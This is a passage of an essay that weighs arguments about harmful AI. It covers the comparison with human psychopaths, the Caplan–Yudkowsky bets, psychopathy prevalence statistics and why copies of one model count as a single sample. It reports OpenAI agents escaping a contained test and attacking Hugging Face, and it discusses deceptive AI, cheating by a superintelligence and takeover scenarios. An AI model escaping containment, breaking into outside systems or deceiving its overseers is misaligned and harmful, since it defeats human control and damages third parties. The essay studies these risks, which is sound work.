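Another reply is that a model's written reasoning shows its intentions. Summerfield and colleagues accepted such reasoning as suggestive, but warned that it may only partly reflect the process that produces a model's answers. This is a problem for anyone who quotes a sinister line as proof of malice. Anthropic's claim to have seen no sign of a model with its own goal has the same problem, because it depends partly on written reasoning.

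Summerfield and colleagues conceded that their comparison fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving rapidly and chimpanzees were not. They did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models.

### What the human comparison is still needed for

AI agents have already done limited harm that their makers did not want, so we no longer need the example of psychopaths to show that this is possible. The sceptic of 2014 said that nobody had discovered anything dangerously unfriendly, or anything that people couldn't box. OpenAI's agents have since escaped from a contained test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. They could still be contained, since Hugging Face eventually shut them out. They are also fairly weak examples of unfriendly AI, because the known damage was to computer systems and private data, and nobody died.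 But OpenAI did not set out to build agents that break into other companies' systems, so this is the kind of case that the sceptic doubted.

None of these cases shows that an AI wanted people to suffer. Models can express hatred after training on a narrow set of bad examples, but they may only be imitating people who feel it. Malicious humans are still the clearest evidence that an intelligent agent can want harm for its own sake, so anyone who argues that a machine could be sadistic has to show that machines could have the same desire.

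Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so anyone who infers from the incidents of 2026 that one could cause a catastrophe is reasoning from known agents to a far more capable one, much as in the human existence argument. The comparison with AI agents is better in one way, because a critic can't dismiss their behaviour as a product of hormones or a bad childhood. But greater ability could change that behaviour. A superintelligence would find fewer tasks impossible and so might have less reason to cheat, but it would probably be much better at cheating when it did.

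## From possible to probable

Someone can accept that a harmful AI is possible and still think it too unlikely to worry about. Caplan took roughly this view in his exchange with Yudkowsky on Econlib in March 2016. He had asked people who fear one particular disaster why it frightens them more than the others. Yudkowsky (2016) responded by asking which of these claims Caplan denied:

1. An intelligent agent can have almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
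2. An AI doesn't have to hate people to hurt them, because many goals give it a reason to seize resources and hide its intentions.
3. AIs may become more capable very quickly, or end up far ahead of humans.
4. Together, these points make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

Caplan accepted claim 2, since no creature is automatically nice, but he rejected claim 4. Passengers board a bus even though they know the driver could be a murderer. He did expect some AIs to be dangerous, but only because governments would deliberately make them so, and he found this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

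In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, not mere possibility. But he didn't give a probability, and he said nobody had good knowledge of when advanced AI would arrive. He seemed to be planning for it to arrive in 8 to 40 years.

Another commenter noticed a tension in Caplan's answer. If claim 2 is true, people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident, without any malicious government being involved. The comparison with governments is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Caplan considers governments very dangerous. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He had written on Econlib (2005) that the great technological danger is anything that helps such governments solve the problem of succession. An AI that never died and kept enforcing the first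 dictator's wishes might solve that problem.

### Betting on the end of the world

The two men later made a bet. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect the money if the world had ended.

The bet reveals less about their probabilities than it seems to, because it is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would pay at most 5% above inflation for a loan if the world were certain to survive would accept Caplan's terms if he put the chance of doom at about 6% or more. Someone who would pay no interest above inflation would have to put it at 50% or more.

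*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 on similar terms, with $500 due on the same date. The debt doubles in less than four years, so the same two borrowers would now need to put the chance of doom at about 40% and 50%. Caplan admits that AI has developed much faster than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction.

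*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet that Colbourn also made with someone else. Colbourn thought there was about a 90% chance of doom if advanced AI arrived. His opponent guessed that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year. Neither called the disaster impossible, so proving that it is possible would not reduce their disagreement.

### What a proof of possibility adds

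Even a tiny probability can matter. In his 2008 post, Caplan valued a life at $10 million and calculated that exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death has an expected cost of $70 billion. If the risk were one in a billion billion billion, the expected cost would be far less than a cent. Both disasters are possible, so anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing them needs to know how probable they are.

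The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar complaint in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He agreed that advanced AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. Members of the institute's community had told him that building advanced AI without a proof of safety was practically the same as killing everyone. He replied that pointing out a scary possibility is very different from arguing that it is likely.

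We can see how much a proof of possibility adds by splitting the probability of a malicious AI into two figures. The first is the chance that intelligent agents can be malicious at all. The second is the chance that somebody builds a malicious AI, given that intelligent agents can be malicious. Suppose that a woman has led such a sheltered life that she has never heard of a malicious person. She puts the first figure at 0.9 and the second at 0.02 (both numbers are invented), so her overall estimate is:

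0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

She then meets a man who poisons dogs because he enjoys their owners' grief. The first figure rises to 1:

1 × 0.02 = 0.02

Her estimate has risen from 1.8% to 2%. It could not have risen further, because the man only removed her doubt about whether malice is possible, and she had little doubt to begin with.

The change would have been much larger if she had been almost sure that intelligence excludes malice. If her first figure had been 0.001, the overall chance would have risen a thousandfold, from 0.00002 to 0.02.

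Meeting the poisoner could also change the second figure. If she learns that he was an ordinary boy until a few bad years made him cruel, she may decide that malice is easy to produce by accident and raise the second figure to 0.06, which triples her estimate. But she would need a reason to think that machines can turn cruel in a similar way. There is some reason to think this of language models, since they learn from what malicious people have written. She might instead learn that he is the only such person in a town of 50,000, decide that malice is rare, and lower the second figure.

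These calculations cover only malicious AI. If she also thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody builds a harmful AI that is indifferent rather than malicious, and counts the two as separate cases, taking the poisoner into account raises her total probability of harmful AI from 11.8% to 12%.

Unlike this woman, everyone who argues about AI has heard of murderers, and their estimates presumably take this into account. Reminding them of psychopaths should change their estimates only if they had overlooked the connection with AI.

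mjgeddes, a reader of Caplan's reply, seriously made a similar calculation, giving each of Yudkowsky's four claims a 50% chance at best, multiplying them to get about 6%, and concluding that we probably have nothing to worry about. But a 6% chance that a superintelligence destroys the world is still worth worrying about. The multiplication is also correct only if each 50% is the chance that a claim is true given that the earlier ones are. If the claims were estimated separately and tend to be true together, 6% is too low.

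The reader doubted the first claim because general intelligence may require consciousness, and conscious parts of an AI might reflect on morality and take over the whole system. Malicious humans are some evidence against this, since they can reflect on morality too. Even if this evidence removed the doubt, the resulting probability would only double to 12.5%.

### The argument turned round

If a few psychopaths are evidence about AI, then the billions of people who are not psychopaths should be evidence too. The optimist in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that humans and language models are the only minds we have seen, and almost none of them are ruthless, so we should expect the next kind of mind not to be ruthless either.

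Someone who uses the human existence argument can consistently take a murderer as proof that malice is possible while denying that the rarity of murderers makes a malicious AI unlikely. One example proves that something is possible, however we found it, but estimating how common it is requires a fair sample. A doctor who treats one patient for an allergy to a new drug knows that the allergy is possible. If she runs an allergy clinic, though, the proportion of her patients who have it is poor evidence of how common it is in the general public.

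### How common psychopathy is

The optimist's "about 100%" is roughly right for humans, if we take psychopathy as a rough measure of ruthlessness. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples with a total of 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. But the rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, and the averages depended on how researchers measured psychopathy and whom they studied:

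| Group or measure | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| General population, all measures | 4.5% |
| General population, Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or a version of it | 1.2% |
| General population, other measures | 5.4% |
| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% |

The PCL-R is the standard measure of psychopathy. An assessor interviews the person, consults records and scores 20 items, such as juvenile delinquency, for a total of up to 40. The usual threshold is 30. Its author developed the checklist with prisoners, so it gives a good deal of weight to crime. Most of the other studies used self-report questionnaires. The figure for workers is the least reliable, because it comes from only three studies with 668 people.

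Among prisoners in North America, 15.7% of the men and 10.3% of the women reached the threshold of 30. An earlier meta-analysis found a rate of 27.8% among homicide offenders. *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* reports a rate of about 7.5% among 590 forensic patients.

The estimated rate of psychopathy depends on the definition, even within the same group of people. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to the personality scores of 682 people and put the rate at around 0.55%, or 1.65% for a milder form. These rates may be slightly too low for Spain as a whole, because psychology students recruited the participants from among their relatives and friends, and psychopaths may have fewer friends. Much of the research also suggests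 that psychopathy is a matter of degree, like height, so any rate depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

These differences hardly affect the optimist's argument, because even at 5.4% very few people are psychopaths. They matter more to anyone using the rate as an estimate for AI. Out of 1,000 independently built systems, we would expect 12 to be psychopathic at the PCL-R rate and 54 at the rate for other measures. Neither estimate would be useful unless humans are a fair sample of possible AIs.

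### Whether humans are a fair sample

Yudkowsky had warned Caplan against a similar inference. Caplan was optimistic partly because new technology has turned out well so far. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had produced all of that technology, and that statistics about the billiard balls in one barrel may not hold for balls from a different barrel. Byrnes makes the same kind of point about the optimist's other example, language models. He argues that expecting a future AI to resemble a language model because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

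Whether ruthlessness would be as rare among AIs as it is among people depends on why most people are not ruthless. A commenter called Swami suggested that humans are nice within their groups because they depend on one another. A farmer who cheats every neighbour has nobody to help him when his barn burns down. A superintelligence that didn't need people would have no such reason to treat them well.

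The rate of psychopathy among humans is therefore a good guide to the rate among some kinds of AI but not others. If engineers copied the brains of randomly chosen people, about the same proportion of the copies should be psychopaths. Language models are a less clear case, because they imitate human writing but their developers then train them further. For a system that learns only by searching for whatever earns a high score, the human rate is almost irrelevant, and according to Byrnes such a system would be ruthless by default.

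Some pessimists instead sample from the vast number of goals a superintelligence could have. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out their argument that, because very few of these goals are compatible with our survival, we should expect a dangerous one unless we have good reason to think that training favours the safe ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects a related argument, that AIs will probably deceive us because there are more possible deceptive systems than honest ones.

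Goertzel found it reasonably plausible, though he wasn't convinced, that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unfriendly. But developers don't pick minds at random. Most ways of combining the contents of a kitchen would taste disgusting, yet most cooks make edible dinners. Cooks can taste the food before serving it, however, while developers can't always tell what goal their training has produced. To estimate the probability of an unfriendly AI, we need evidence about how often particular training methods go wrong rather than a count of possible goals or kind humans.

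### Why a million copies are one draw

Millions of copies of language models are already running, and nearly all of them behave well. This is weaker evidence that future AI will be friendly than the number of copies suggests, because copies of the same model are not independent samples. The sample size is closer to the number of distinct models.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent draws are all good, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad ones is below about 3/*n*. If a million independently built AIs all turned out harmless, we could be 95% confident that the rate of harmful ones was below about 3 in a million. For a single draw, the exact limit is 95%, so we learn very little from one harmless model about how often the method that produced it yields a harmful one.

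Copies given different tasks may not behave in exactly the same way, and separately trained models may still have a good deal in common. A standard formula allows for this:

effective number of draws = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the systems are in the respect we care about, from 0 for unrelated systems to 1 for perfect copies. A million systems count as one draw if ρ is 1, and as only about ten if ρ is 0.1.

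What counts as one example depends on the question. A developer can learn a lot about how often one model lies to customers from a million conversations with it, provided they resemble the conversations it will have later. But to find out how often the training method produces models that lie, the developer would have to train many models separately. Similarly, the billions of humans are a huge sample of people, but only one example of an intelligent species that can build computers.

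The average number of malicious systems is the same for copies as for independent systems, but the danger is different. If each of a million independent systems has a 2% chance of being malicious, about 20,000 will be malicious, and the other 980,000 could help stop them. If the million systems are perfect copies of one model, there is a 98% chance that none is malicious and a 2% chance that they all are.

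A commenter on Caplan's post, James of Seattle, hoped that a society of AIs would have its own Interpol to find and stop dangerous members. Human societies work somewhat like this, because most people are not psychopaths and can help catch those who are. But if the other AIs were copies of the dangerous one, they would share its goals and have no reason to stop it for our sake.

Even separately trained systems may fail in the same way. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that, if advanced AIs are similar enough, whether the first one has the right goals will largely determine whether the later ones do. Success with the first would then be very reassuring about its successors, but failure would be hard to correct.

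### Who still needs a proof of possibility

Caplan and Goertzel already accept that AI could do great harm, so they don't need a proof that it is possible. Such a proof is for people who think that a harmful AI is impossible or that the idea makes no sense. If someone puts the chance that a harmful AI is possible at 0, the overall chance of harm is also 0, so that person has no reason to care how often training goes wrong.

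"entirelyuseless", a reader of Yudkowsky's post, came close to this position, arguing that the AIs people actually build will not have utility functions, so they will not pursue goals in Yudkowsky's sense, let alone destructive ones. Malicious humans are a good reply to the last step. A poisoner probably has no utility function either, and may be quite confused about what he wants from life, but he can still kill someone.

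The reader was talking about machines that people raise in a human world, not about what is possible in principle, so a perfect copy of a poisoner's brain would be beside the point. The AI agents that have already broken into companies' systems are better evidence because people actually built them. The reader might object that a machine without a utility function would lack even a poisoner's muddled purposes, but these agents kept working towards a result through many steps, whether or not they had one.
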